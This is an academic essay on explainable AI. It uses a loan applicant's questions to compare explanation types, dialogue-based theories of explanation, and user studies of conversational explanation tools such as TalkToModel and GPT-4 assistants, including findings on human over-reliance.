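| How to be that | What would get me approved? | A counterfactual | It may name something she can't change |
| How to still be this | How much more could I borrow and still be approved? | Ranges or rules within which the output stays the same | The rule may have exceptions |
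| What if | What if I cleared my debts? | The model's output for the changed application | Other facts about her might change too |
| Performance | How often is it wrong? | Accuracy figures, uncertainty estimates and known limitations | Results in tests may differ from results in use |
| Data | What did it learn from? | Documentation of the training data | Running the model can't supply this |
| Output | What is the score for? | Documentation of the system's scope and proper use | It depends on what the lender does with the score |

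Designers' most concrete complaints were about answering "why" questions with feature importances. One worked on a tool that predicted which clothes would sell. LIME might show that a pair of jeans was predicted not to sell because it was boot cut, but she wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have done better. Designers of systems that analyse text similarly complained that when a system made a mistake, highlighting the words that contributed to its output did not help users see why it had not given the right answer.

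The guide also recommends much the same technique for "why not?" and "how to be that?", which is to find changes that would alter the output. This works if the applicant wants advice in both cases. But "Why didn't you approve me?" can be a complaint, and a fact that supports a complaint may be useless as advice. Software that receives only the category of her question can't determine which she needs. Fouilhé and colleagues' planner similarly answers "why not?", "what if?" and "can I?" from the same calculated conflicts between goals, changing only the wording. This is reasonable there, because a conflict between two goals is relevant to all three questions.

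A more serious mismatch occurs when a user asks about the world and the method explains only the model. Liao and colleagues tried out their guide with a team whose system predicted patients' risk of events such as unplanned hospital admissions. One participant wanted to know whether she could adjust a patient's care. The researchers classed this as a "how to be that" question, with lower risk as the desired output. For such questions, they suggest showing which features would alter the prediction if they changed. Suppose the model rates patients who take many drugs as high-risk. Stopping some of the drugs would lower the prediction but might make the patient worse, so the counterfactual would be a dangerous answer to her question even though it was faithful to the model.

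One of the IBM designers gave a milder example from a tool that predicts late deliveries. Users want to know the reason for a delay because it determines what they do next. They can do nothing about bad weather, but a smaller problem might need only a phone call. A list of the features behind the prediction would help them if those features caused the delay, but a model can predict delays from things that occur alongside them without causing them. No measure of fidelity would show that the features are not causes, because the list may still describe the model correctly.

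### Questions that no proxy can answer

The last three rows of the table raise a different problem for the definition of an explanation as an accurate proxy. Such a proxy repeats the model's mistakes, so the applicant could not learn from it how often the model is wrong. Measuring that means comparing the model's predictions with whether borrowers repaid. Even the lender can do this only for the people it lent to, because it never finds out whether those it refused would have repaid.

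The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), takes a correspondingly broad view in its guidance for organisations that use AI to make decisions about people. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* distinguishes six types of explanation:

- A rationale explanation gives the reasons for a decision in accessible language.
- A responsibility explanation identifies who developed and manages the system, and whom to contact for a human review.
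- A data explanation covers the data used in the decision and in training the model.
- A fairness explanation describes the steps taken against bias and whether the person received equitable treatment.
- A safety and performance explanation concerns accuracy, reliability, security and robustness.
- An impact explanation describes the effects that the system and its decisions may have on the person and on society.

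Each type of explanation can cover the outcome of one decision or the process by which an organisation designed and runs its system. A proxy of the model is most useful for explaining the rationale behind a single decision. It can also help explain fairness, for which the ICO suggests telling people how the system treated others similar to them, which is close to the question about the neighbour. The ICO gives the example of testing whether someone with similar characteristics but a different ethnicity or gender would get the same decision. A lender could do this by running the model on an altered application.

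For the other types, a proxy helps little or not at all. It might show that a missed payment counted against the applicant, but it can't show which company reported the payment or whether the record belongs to someone else with the same name. It also can't show which team reviews complaints, because that information isn't in the model. The ICO says that responsibility is, strictly speaking, entirely a matter of process, although it still expects organisations to tell people how to request a review and what happens next.

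The ICO starts from a dictionary definition of explanation, "details or reasons that someone gives to make something clear or easy to understand", and "details" covers almost any helpful information, even a contact address. One could fairly object that a contact address doesn't explain anything, and Guidotti and colleagues would presumably call much of this documentation. The choice of word matters less than the consequences for the lender. If it buys software that produces only feature importances and counterfactuals, it will be unable to answer several questions that the ICO expects people to have. Its answers to those questions also have to be checked differently. To verify a statement about the training data, an auditor has to examine the lender's records, because experiments on the model can't settle it.

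The ICO advises organisations to choose among the six types of explanation according to the decision and the audience, and doesn't require them to give everyone all six. This is sensible, because six explanations at once would be as hard to read as the twenty-condition rule. But unless an applicant can tell the lender what she wants to know, the lender has to guess.

### Not knowing what to ask

A loan applicant may not be able to formulate her questions. Fouilhé and colleagues ran a pilot study of their planner before the main experiment and found that lay users often struggled to do so. These users asked only a narrow range of questions and used the explanations less than the researchers had intended. The paper mentions the pilot briefly, as the reason for adding a component that suggests questions, so it is weak evidence of how common the difficulty is. Still, most loan applicants have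 less encouragement to ask questions than these users, who had a task to complete and a system ready to answer them.

The hospital project provides similar evidence. The team interviewed nine doctors and research nurses, asking each what they would want to understand about the system and what questions it would have to answer for them to trust it. Even with this prompting, they asked between three and twelve questions each, six on average. Liao and colleagues observed that experience with AI affected both how many questions people asked and how varied they were. The person who asked twelve had worked extensively with AI systems. She began with the patient's risk and what she could do about it. When the interviewer asked what would make her comfortable using the system, she asked about the choice of algorithm and the medical conditions of the patients in the training data. She wanted to know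 when to rely on her own experience instead of the system. Someone who doesn't know that a model learns from past patients has no reason to ask about those patients.

People can also ask questions that rest on a mistake. Van Fraassen uses the term "corrective answer" for a response that denies something the question takes for granted. If the applicant asks why the model penalises freelancers, but the model has no information about how people are employed, the right response is to tell her so. An explaining agent that only recognised a "why" question and returned the three most important factors would leave her false belief in place, and might strengthen it if one of them was irregular income. The participants who thought that a song recommender listened to the singer's tone of voice could easily have asked such a question.

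A lender can't treat the questions it receives as a complete record of what applicants need to know. Suppose an applicant's file includes a missed payment that belongs to someone else. Asking where the lender got its data would help her most, but she has no reason to ask that if the lender's letter mentions only her debts and her postcode.

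## What does it mean to treat an explanation as an interaction?

Suppose the lender's letter does mention the missed payment, and the applicant phones to say that she has never missed one. The lender has learned something new, and the question has changed from why the model refused her to whose payment it was. On an interactive view, calls like this are part of explaining, rather than something that happens afterwards.

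### The spider dialogue

Miller's conversation between a person and "ExplAgent", the imaginary program that labels images of arthropods, contains only four questions. He didn't intend it to be realistic, but it shows how much an explaining agent has to keep track of.

The person first asks why ExplAgent labelled an image a spider instead of a beetle. She assumes that the program chose "spider" and could have chosen "beetle". ExplAgent has no earlier exchange to draw on, but it has to predict which difference will be meaningful to her. It chooses the number of legs, which is eight for a spider and six for a beetle.

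She then asks why ExplAgent inferred eight legs instead of six. The number six comes from ExplAgent's earlier reply, so the program needs a record of that reply to interpret her question. She seems to accept for now that eight legs would indicate a spider, but to doubt that the animal has eight. Repeating the comparison with beetles would not help, so ExplAgent counts the legs and highlights them on the image.

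She then asks how ExplAgent knows that spiders have eight legs, which suggests that she now accepts the count. It replies that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training set were labelled as spiders. Strictly speaking, this doesn't answer her question, because it shows that eight-legged animals are usually spiders, not that spiders usually have eight legs. The reply could be true even if half the spiders in the training images had a leg hidden.

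The reply also seems to cause a misunderstanding. She objects that an octopus can have eight legs too and asks why ExplAgent didn't choose that, apparently thinking that "octopus" was one of the available labels. ExplAgent answers that it classifies only arthropods, but a real program would have to infer her unstated belief to give this answer. If it took her question at face value, it might say that octopuses have soft bodies, which is true but would leave her believing that the program could recognise an octopus.

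The dialogue ends there without showing whether she understood or gave up. To hold such a conversation, an explaining agent needs a record of what both sides have said, a model of the user's beliefs, a way to notice misunderstandings and a rule for when to stop. An agent that gives only a single answer needs at most the model of the user's beliefs.

### The rules of conversation

The psychologist Denis Hilton argued in 1990 that explaining is a form of conversation. As Miller reports, Hilton thought that an explainer is trying to close a gap in the listener's knowledge, and should follow the rules that the philosopher Paul Grice had proposed for cooperative conversation:

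- Quality: don't say what you believe to be false or lack sufficient evidence for.
- Quantity: give as much information as the conversation requires, and no more.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

The rule of quantity implies that an explainer should leave out causes the listener already knows. Miller describes an experiment by Slugoski and colleagues in which people did this. Participants read a police report about George, who had been charged with assault after a school fight, and explained his behaviour to someone else. Some were told that this listener already knew about George, and others that the listener knew the circumstances of the fight. Participants adjusted their explanations to supply what they thought the listener didn't know.

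Too much information can do harm as well. In another experiment that Miller describes, Tetlock and Boettger told people that a student studied for either 3 or 31 hours a week and asked them to predict his grades. People made less extreme predictions when the description also contained irrelevant facts. The effect disappeared in a later study when the researchers said they had picked the information at random. This suggests that people had been relying on the rule of relevance and had assumed the extra facts mattered. An applicant who finds an unimportant factor in her letter will probably assume the lender had a reason to mention it.

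Listeners also draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out. Grice's rules thus explain why a true letter that mentions only the applicant's debts can mislead her into thinking her postcode didn't matter. She will reasonably assume that the lender has told her all she needs to know.

### Passing on understanding

Walton (2004), in *A new dialectical theory of explanation*, defines a successful explanation as a transfer of understanding from the person who answers to the person who asks. An argument aims to persuade someone of something she doubts. The applicant accepts that the lender refused her, so she wants an explanation of the refusal. She doesn't accept that she missed a payment, so the lender has to argue that she did, and more explanation won't help. ExplAgent also switches from explaining to arguing when it highlights the legs.

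In Walton's example, an office worker, Arlene, shows her colleague Bob how to use the photocopier. She doesn't explain what photocopying is, because she knows he has used other machines. He asks about whatever is still unclear, such as how to make two-sided copies from one-sided originals. Early expert systems mostly lacked a model of what the user knew. They displayed chains of rules, which Walton calls "trace explanations" and contrasts with "deep" explanations, which also take account of the user's knowledge.

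To record the conversation, Walton uses the philosopher Charles Hamblin's idea of a commitment store, a list of the statements each participant has accepted so far. Accepting one statement can commit a speaker to others, and withdrawing it can require withdrawing those too. If the lender says that only debts counted against the applicant and later cites her postcode, the store contains a contradiction that the lender has to address.

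Walton also treats the store as a model of what each participant understands. This seems too generous, because people often accept statements they don't understand, and Walton warns that confidence that one has understood can be highly misleading. *A dialogue system specification for explanation* (Walton, 2011) addresses this by shifting the dialogue, after the explanation, to an examination that checks whether the questioner has understood. Miller traces the idea of such a test to the philosopher Michael Scriven, who thought that someone who understands a topic should be able to answer new questions about it as well as repeat what she heard. Walton also lets the parties stop for practical reasons, since otherwise a user who never understood could ask for explanations forever.

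Users can't always say what has confused them. EDGE, a program that Alison Cawsey built in the early 1990s to explain complex subjects, had a "what?" button they could press when this happened. The program then guessed at the cause and tried to clear up the confusion. It also kept a model of the user's knowledge and expertise, which it updated by asking her questions and noting when she wanted clarification. EDGE showed that such a program was possible, but Miller describes its evaluation as anecdotal and based on a small number of people, so the evaluation is weak evidence that it worked well.

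### Building an explanation together

Rohlfing, Cimiano and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation as a Social Practice*, find the word "transfer" too narrow because it suggests that the explainer already has the right explanation and only has to deliver it. They think the explainer and user together construct both the explanation and what is being explained, which is a "moving target". In the applicant's phone call, for example, neither side planned to discuss whose payment it was.

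They describe two activities that make this possible, monitoring and scaffolding. Monitoring means watching for signs that the other person has or hasn't understood. *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (2025) mentions diagnostic and verification questions for this. Rohlfing and colleagues cite an experiment in which pairs of people who couldn't monitor each other made eight times as many errors as pairs who could. The pairs were not explaining anything, however, and Rohlfing and colleagues say that researchers still need to confirm such findings for explanatory conversations. Scaffolding, a term from research on how adults help children, means giving temporary help just above the learner's current level.

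Their framework can be written in simplified notation:

- C(t) is what the user understands at time t.
- M(t) is the explainer's estimate of C(t).
- G(t) is what the explainer wants the user to understand.

The explainer can't observe C(t), so it chooses each step by comparing M(t) with G(t). Rohlfing and colleagues leave open how to calculate the difference.

This can go wrong even if the explainer closes the gap. Its estimate of what the user understands may be mistaken, because users feel pressure to show they have understood. Rohlfing and colleagues cite a finding that students asked a robot more questions than they asked a human teacher, and an applicant on the phone might say "I see" just to end an awkward call. The goal can also change during the conversation. That is sensible when she raises a new problem, but the lender could also close the gap by deciding that she doesn't need to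 know about the postcode. Above all, the notation doesn't include the decision maker, so an explainer that is wrong about the model can reach its goal by passing its mistake on to the user.

### A protocol from 398 dialogues

Walton's system and ExplAgent are both idealised, whereas Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) based *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* on real conversations. They collected 398 explanation dialogues from 20 transcripts, including journalists' interviews, chatbot conversations, question sessions on Reddit and US Supreme Court hearings. They labelled each segment by hand with codes such as "why question", "counter argument" and "explainee affirmation", grouped the codes into categories, and derived a protocol from the order in which they occurred.

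The protocol treats a conversation as a game with permitted moves. These are the main ones, with invented examples from the applicant's call:

| Move | Who makes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Begin | Either side | She asks why the lender refused her |
| Explain | Explainer | The lender mentions her debts and a missed payment |
| Return question | Either side | She asks which payment it means |
| Explain further | Explainer | The lender names a phone bill |
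| Affirm | Either side | She says that she understands |
| Begin an argument | Usually the user | She says that she paid the bill |
| Accept or counter the argument | Either side | The lender agrees, or cites its records |

After an opening question, the explainer can explain or ask what the user means. After an explanation, the user can affirm it, ask a follow-up question or dispute it. A dispute starts an argument within the explanation, and the conversation can return to the explanation afterwards. Further questions continue the same explanation unless they introduce a new topic, which starts a new explanation.

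Madumal and colleagues tested the protocol with 14 people playing a computer version of Ticket to Ride, a board game about building railways. A program predicted each opponent's next routes, partly from where the opponent was looking, and a hidden researcher turned the predictions into chat messages. Of 101 dialogues, 96 fitted the protocol. In the other five, players made overlapping moves, for instance by starting an argument before getting an answer to a question.

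The hidden researcher was following the protocol, so only the players could depart from it, which makes the result less impressive. The result shows that people can talk this way without much difficulty, but not that they understood the predictions any better.

The protocol also has no examination. Madumal and colleagues say that their version of one is the user affirming that she has understood. The protocol doesn't require moves to be true either. In one dialogue, the agent predicted that the opponent would build from Pittsburgh to Houston. The player replied that he was going to El Paso, and the agent agreed, saying that his gaze was now on El Paso. The agent may have been right, but the protocol would have allowed the same reply from an agent that agreed only because the player had objected.

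### Learning what the user can follow

*Providing personalized Explanations* (Luo, Studer and Dastani, 2023) gives a stricter account of understanding. The paper represents an explanation as a tree of statements leading to a claim. A user understands the explanation if she can justify every starting assumption and every step.

Suppose the lender tells the applicant that (A) her repayments take up 60% of her income, so (B) the model puts her in its highest risk band, so (C) it refused her. Let t be her justification for A, d₁ her justification for the step from A to B, and d₂ her justification for the step from B to C. Her justification for C is then

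d₂ · (d₁ · t)

If she doesn't see where the 60% comes from, a placeholder, x, replaces t, and the expression becomes d₂ · (d₁ · x). If she accepts the figure but not the step to B, the expression becomes d₂ · x. She understands the explanation only if no placeholders remain. An unrelated reason to believe C is not enough, because she could have one without following this explanation.

The explainer doesn't know in advance which steps she can justify. After each explanation she gives feedback, which the explainer uses to update its beliefs about her background and choose what to say next. If she asks why 60% is too much, for example, the lender could add a step about what borrowers usually have left for other bills, provided the model really takes this into account. Luo and colleagues prove that the conversation will end with her having a justification for the claim, as long as the explainer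 is aware of an explanation she can understand. This condition is demanding, because an employee who has only a list of feature importances may not know any explanation that she could follow.

A more basic limitation is that people in this model can hold only true beliefs. The model can therefore represent a user who lacks a piece of knowledge, but not one who mistakenly believes that "octopus" was an available label. Explanations can also only add to the user's beliefs. Walton's commitment stores are better suited to representing mistakes, because participants can withdraw statements as well as add them.

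### Is a refusal letter an explanation?

If an explanation is an exchange, an unanswered letter does not seem to be an explanation. *Mama Always Had a Way of Explaining Things So I Could Understand* (2022), which presents a collection of explanatory dialogues, takes Rohlfing and colleagues to mean that explanations in general succeed only if both sides construct them. That claim is too strong, because Bob could have learned to make two-sided copies from the photocopier's manual, although it might have taken him longer.

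A better reply is that the letter is one turn in a conversation that may end there. The lender answers a question it expects the applicant to ask, and can tailor the answer to what she probably knows, as people did when they explained George's behaviour. Madumal and colleagues' protocol allows a conversation to end with an explanation, and this was the most common ending in five of their six types of dialogue. Miller also stresses that the exchange doesn't have to be spoken, so clicking on part of a chart could count as asking a question.

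On this weaker view, a letter can be an explanation, but the lender can't tell whether it has worked just by sending it. The lender can reduce the risk of failure by testing the letter on other readers first, which amounts to monitoring in advance. It still needs to let the applicant reply, because test readers can't tell it that the missed payment in her file belongs to someone else.

### Can a false account succeed?

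If an explanation succeeds whenever the user is satisfied, a false one can easily succeed. An applicant who hears the convincing but false story about her short time in her job may thank the lender and hang up, and that conversation would count as complete under Madumal and colleagues' protocol.

Walton's examination would show whether the applicant had misheard the lender's explanation, but not whether the explanation was wrong. If the lender asked her what would happen after two years in the job, she would answer that she would get the loan, and a lender that believed its own explanation would mark this as correct. The examination tests the explanation only if the lender gets the right answer by changing her length of employment in the model's input and running the model again.

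The strongest defence of the interactive view is to require every reply to be accurate, which is compatible with treating explanation as a conversation. Grice's rule of quality only partly meets this requirement, because an explainer with good evidence can follow it and still be mistaken. Luo and colleagues set a stricter standard, since in their model nobody can fully justify a false claim.

The earlier replies would need checking as well as the last, because users base their questions on them. Suppose ExplAgent had recognised the spider by the web behind it. Its opening reply about legs would be a false account of its decision, and the person would next ask how it counted them. Its replies could be consistent with one another without describing what the program did.

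True replies can add up to a false impression, so the lender should check what the applicant believes at the end as well as checking each reply. Few people would want to be tested by a lender that has just refused them, so an employee could instead ask the applicant what she plans to do next, and correct her if she plans only to pay off her debts.

### Can two people check the same explanation?

If the applicant and her neighbour ask different questions, they will have different conversations and may end up understanding different things. An auditor might then object that there is no single explanation to check. Walton considers a related objection, that understanding is too "subjective" to be part of a theory of explanation. He replies that explanations depend on what each person already understands, but that a dialogue still has rules and a record of what each side has accepted.

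The record makes much of the checking possible. Suppose the lender told the applicant that the model would have approved her without the missed payment. Any auditor with access to the model can check this by deleting the payment and running the model again, and the result doesn't depend on whom the lender was talking to. Whether she understood the explanation does depend on her, but an auditor can investigate that by asking her to predict other decisions. Luo and colleagues' model makes a similar distinction, because the same tree of statements can be clear to one person and not to another.

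An auditor with several transcripts can also find contradictions that no single user would notice. If the lender told one applicant that its model doesn't use postcodes and told another that her postcode had counted against her, one of the statements must be false. But different answers aren't necessarily contradictory, because the right answer depends on the foil, so the auditor needs the questions as well as the answers. The auditor also needs anything the lender highlighted on a screen.

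This is much more work than checking one standard letter. A lender that holds thousands of conversations can have only a sample checked, so an occasional false reply could easily go unnoticed.

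## Do people understand a system better when they can question it?

A lender with thousands of applicants would need software to answer most of their questions. Building it makes sense only if applicants or loan officers understand more than they would from a letter or a chart. Experiments so far have had mixed results. People usually like being able to ask questions, and in one study they predicted a model's behavior better afterwards than people who had read a fixed report. In other studies they learned no more than people given a fixed text. In a large experiment on loan decisions, people given explanations followed the model more often than people without them, even when it was wrong.

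### One question's route through TalkToModel

TalkToModel is an early example of such software. It answers typed questions about models that classify records, such as loan applications or patient files. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, present it as a way for people without technical skills to examine a model. (Some of them had earlier shown how to fool LIME and SHAP, the two methods it uses to rank features.)

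In one example, a user examines a model that predicts diabetes from eight features. She asks how important body mass index (BMI) is for the model's predictions about patients over thirty.

First, a language model translates her question into a formal query equivalent to "select the patients whose age is above 30, then find the rank of BMI among the features". The program lets the language model write only queries that are valid in its query language, so it can always run the result. But a valid query can still be wrong. If the language model left out the age condition, she would get a correct answer about all patients instead. The reply repeats the conditions it applied, which gives her some protection, but she would have to notice that the age condition was missing.

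Next, an execution engine runs the query. Explanation methods often disagree, so the engine tries LIME with four different settings and a version of SHAP, and keeps whichever explanation scores highest for fidelity. To score an explanation of a case x, it adds small random changes to the features that the explanation ranks highest, and measures how far the model's output moves:

score = Σ (k = 1 to K) average of |f(x) − f(x with noise added to the top k features)|

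Here f(x) is the probability the model gives, and K is half the number of features. A high score means the top-ranked features affect the output. But the best of five explanations can still be poor. Because the changes are small, the test could also miss a feature that matters only when it changes a lot.

Finally, the program fills in a template to produce a reply, which states that BMI has an average rank of 2.86 out of eight and is "highly important" for these predictions. The template prevents the program from inventing anything, but the user can still misread the reply. The average rank doesn't show whether BMI made little difference for some patients, and she might think "highly important" describes BMI's role in diabetes when it only describes its role in the model. Another reply in the same conversation states that the model is wrong about 100% of the patients who fit a certain rule,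 but only two patients fit it.

Slack and colleagues tested the first step separately. They wrote 50 questions for each of three datasets, paired each question with the correct query, and paid online workers to reword the questions. Removing poor rewordings left 536 questions. The best language model produced exactly the right query for 63.5% of the questions about German loan applicants, 66.4% of those about criminal defendants and 76.8% of those about diabetes. Its scores were lower, at 44.6%, 24.1% and 51.2%, on questions that needed a combination of operations missing from its training examples.

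Slack and colleagues call this a high degree of accuracy, which seems generous for a program that might advise a doctor. But exact matching is a strict test, because it can count a query as wrong even if it would return the right answer. When people used the finished program, it failed on only 6 of more than 1,000 messages. Their questions were probably simpler than those in the test, though, and a wrong but valid query wouldn't necessarily have looked like a failure.

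### Finding answers

Those messages came from 45 healthcare workers, nearly all with little or no knowledge of machine learning, and 13 machine learning professionals. Each answered ten multiple-choice questions about the diabetes model, five using TalkToModel and five using a popular dashboard, a set of screens where users select charts and statistics. One question was whether glucose mattered more than age for a particular patient. Participants could also answer that they couldn't tell.

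| | Healthcare workers, dashboard | Healthcare workers, TalkToModel | Professionals, dashboard | Professionals, TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Correct, of those answered | 66.1% | 91.8% | 62.5% | 100% |

If unanswered questions count as failures, the healthcare workers got about 79% of the questions right with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard. Across all participants, the median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 with the dashboard. Among the healthcare workers, 82% found TalkToModel easier and 73% said they would be more likely to use it in future. Only 54% of the professionals said they would be more likely to use it, although they had made no mistakes with it. One of them preferred to look at the data himself and reach his own conclusion.

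These large differences show that people found answers, but not that they understood the model. Someone who asks whether glucose mattered more than age can copy the reply and may still be no better at predicting what the model will do with the next patient. The dashboard's biggest weakness was also navigation. Nearly half of all mistakes with it came from two questions about the most important features for one patient. To answer them, users had to open the right tab, select the patient and sort the features.

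The experiment by Sovrano and Vitali, who adapted Achinstein's theory of explaining for software, has a similar problem. For *Generating User-Centred Explanations via Illocutionary Question Answering* (2021), they recruited 68 students to use two systems, IBM's loan demonstration and a predictor of heart disease. All the students saw the system's output and a basic explanation of it. One group also got the supporting material as a static text of more than 50 pages per system. Another could click on terms to open short overviews that answered "how" and "why" questions. The last group had overviews that covered more kinds of question, and a box for typing their own questions.

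The students then took a quiz on each system, with seven questions about the loan system and 18 about heart disease. Students with the question box scored higher on both quizzes than those with the static text. Because Sovrano and Vitali made three comparisons for each measure, a standard correction lowers the threshold for significance from p = 0.05 to about 0.016. The loan result is significant at that threshold (p = 0.009), but the heart disease result isn't (p = 0.032). Both comparisons also excluded students whose questionnaire answers suggested they enjoyed thinking unusually much or little, so they included far fewer than 68 people.

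Much of the heart disease quiz was about medicine, with questions such as what LDL is and how to prevent a stroke. A student could answer these without knowing anything about the model. Oddly, students with the question box did better than those with only the "how" and "why" overviews even on the loan system questions that anyone could answer from the first screen. Perhaps being able to ask questions made them pay more attention. But Sovrano and Vitali did not test the students beforehand, so the groups may have differed from the start.

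### Predicting the model

Forward simulation, in which people guess a model's output, is a more direct test of understanding. In *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*, Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024) used it with a model that uses facts such as age and occupation to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

Participants first classified several people using only their intuition. In the learning phase, they guessed the outcome for a person, saw the model's prediction and studied explanations of it, and then predicted the outcome for a slightly altered version of the same person. One group got the explanations as a written report. The other group clicked buttons to ask preset questions, such as which attributes mattered most or what would happen if one attribute changed, and the answers appeared in a chat window. The buttons avoided the risk of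 a language model misinterpreting the questions. In the final phase, both groups saw the people from the first phase again, without explanations, and predicted how the model would classify them.

The groups had done about equally well by intuition, but after seeing the explanations, the group that chose questions predicted the model's behaviour better (p ≈ 0.004). Both groups had access to the same explanations, so the advantage seems to come from the way they received them. Choosing a question might make people think about what they don't know, or a short answer might be easier to absorb than a full report. The experiment can't separate these possibilities. The participants who asked questions did not think they had understood more and were no more confident in their predictions.

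Mindlin and colleagues recruited 200 people but analysed only 107, because they excluded anyone who rushed, failed attention checks or justified a prediction with "work-life balance", a random attribute they had added as a trap. The result is therefore more informative about attentive people than about applicants who skim the chat. They had also changed the material after a pilot study in which 80 computer science students struggled with medical terms and couldn't remember numerical thresholds, so the advantage might be smaller for a model with less familiar inputs.

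A more recent experiment found no advantage. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) asked 42 people to forecast hourly bicycle rentals with the help of a readable model, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature. The researchers had trained it on too little data, so it made visible mistakes, such as predicting more rentals in high winds. Everyone could see plots of each feature's contribution. Some participants could also question an assistant based on an OpenAI language model, while the others had a fixed list of questions and answers.

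After practising on 16 cases with feedback, participants forecast new ones without either kind of help. They then answered questions about how the model worked and where it went wrong. Those who had used the assistant got 50% of the questions about the model right, compared with 47% for those who had used the fixed list. For questions about its errors, the scores were 34% and 31%. The assistant group's forecasts were slightly worse, with an average error of 101 rentals instead of 98. None of these differences was significant.

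Kruschel and colleagues present their results as preliminary, but the small effects they observed don't justify their conclusion that a much larger sample would probably not change the results substantially. An experiment with about 20 people per group will usually miss anything but a large difference, and a small observed effect is compatible with a moderate real one. Participants also made only modest use of the help they had, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when people do ask questions.

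Both groups made more accurate forecasts than the model, whose average error was 121. But participants had practised with feedback and already knew that people cycle less in strong winds, so this isn't good evidence that the explanations worked.

### Deciding whether to follow the model

A loan officer needs to know what the model will recommend and when to overrule it. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) tested this with 306 people, who each judged ten loan applications. For each one, participants decided on their own, then saw the model's recommendation and could change their minds.

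One group saw only the recommendation. A second had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including SHAP scores and the smallest change that would reverse the recommendation. A third got the same explanations from a chatbot with buttons and menus. A fourth used a version of this chatbot that also highlighted the features participants had relied on in their first decision. The last group could type any question to an assistant based on the language model GPT-4, which chose an explanation method and described the result in fluent text.

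The model was right about 70% of the time. No group did better than that on average, so people would have made more correct decisions by copying it. The bigger problem becomes visible if one works out how often they followed the model when it was wrong. Let a be the proportion of decisions in which a group agreed with the model, and c the proportion it got right. In a yes-or-no task, people are right if they agree with a correct recommendation or reject a wrong one. If the model was wrong about exactly three applications in ten, the proportion of all decisions in which people agreed with a wrong recommendation is

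w = (a − c + 0.3) / 2

For the GPT-4 group, this is (0.89 − 0.63 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.28, out of a possible 0.30. The last two columns of the table come from this calculation and could be off by a point or two because the published averages are rounded.

| Explanations | Agreed with the model | Decided correctly | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 62% | 76% | 70% |
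| Dashboard | 86% | 65% | 86% | 85% |
| Chatbot with buttons | 89% | 67% | 90% | 87% |
| Chatbot that raised users' own criteria | 85% | 64% | 85% | 85% |
| GPT-4 assistant | 89% | 63% | 87% | 93% |

Every kind of explanation made people agree more often with the model's mistakes as well as its correct recommendations. Accepting the mistakes is over-reliance, and the GPT-4 group accepted nearly all of them. He and colleagues write in their abstract that the language model amplified over-reliance, and the last column suggests the same. But overall agreement did not differ significantly among the groups with explanations, so there is stronger evidence that explanations in general increase over-reliance than that GPT-4 increases it further.

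They suggest that people had an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which having an explanation makes them overestimate how well they understand. This is plausible and would account for the extra agreement. But people may also be a little more inclined to accept a recommendation after spending several minutes reading reasons for it and none against it. The GPT-4 group spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, compared with 22 for the group without explanations.

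The abstract also states that the conversational interface can improve people's understanding of the system, but the paper's own test of this hypothesis didn't support it. On the one objective measure of understanding, the GPT-4 group did significantly worse than the other three groups with explanations. Participants named the three features that had most influenced their decision, and the researchers compared these with the model's most important features according to SHAP. This measure isn't ideal, because a person could know which features the model uses and sensibly rely on others.

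### Making a plan

In the loan experiment, the model made the recommendation and participants could only accept or reject it. Fouilhé and colleagues studied a task in which people used explanations to improve their own plans. Their 131 participants had to choose activities for a family's afternoon. There were 19 possible goals, each worth a number of points, and 224 sets of conflicting goals. A planner could compute which goals were compatible, but it didn't have their point values.

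Half of the participants chose questions from a menu and received answers written from templates. The other half could type questions or click on ones that a language model suggested. If a user asked how she could find time to cook dinner, one language model translated the question into a formal query about the goal "cook dinner". The planner's explanation software then calculated that she would have to drop the sports match, and another language model put this answer into a sentence. As in TalkToModel, the language models handled the wording and conventional software did the reasoning.

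The researchers checked 100 of the typed or suggested questions and found that the software translated 91 correctly. This is better than TalkToModel's scores, but the numbers aren't directly comparable because the planner supports only a handful of question types. The software typically failed by asking for an unnecessary clarification or by passing the question to the language model that writes the replies without consulting the planner. The second mistake is worse because the user gets a fluent answer with no calculation behind it. The researchers did not measure how accurately the language model put the planner's results into words.

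People who used the language models rated the explanations as more helpful than the menu group did, but their plans were not significantly better, averaging 20.8 points compared with 20.5. They asked half as many questions, partly because a single question such as "Can I add any other goals?" replaced many separate menu choices.

### Why the results differ

| Study | What people used | Participants | What the study measured | Result |
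|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack and colleagues | Typed questions or a dashboard; everyone used both | 45 healthcare workers, 13 professionals | Finding answers to ten questions | Typed questions much better and faster |
| Sovrano and Vitali | Long static text, clickable overviews, or overviews with a question box | 68 students | Quiz scores, satisfaction | Question box better than static text; clear only for the loan system |
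| Mindlin and colleagues | Preset questions or a static report | 107 analysed | Predicting the model; self-rated understanding | Better prediction, no difference in self-ratings |
| He and colleagues | No explanations, a dashboard, or one of three chat interfaces | 306 | Loan decisions, agreement with the model, choice of features | More agreement, no significant gain in accuracy |
| Fouilhé and colleagues | Typed and suggested questions, or a menu with templates | 131 | Value of the plan; ratings | Higher ratings, plans about equally good |
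| Kruschel and colleagues | Language-model assistant or fixed questions and answers | 42 | Forecasts, knowledge of the model and its errors | No significant differences |

Being able to question a system seems to help most when the alternative is bad. The gains were clearest when the alternative was a dashboard that people found hard to navigate, a static text of more than 50 pages or a report that listed everything at once. Typed conversation made no measurable difference when the alternative was a well-chosen list of questions and answers, or a menu that let people ask questions. The experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure why, but the pattern suggests that being able to pick out the answer you need matters more than being able to type. A lender might get much of the benefit from a web page that answers a dozen good questions.

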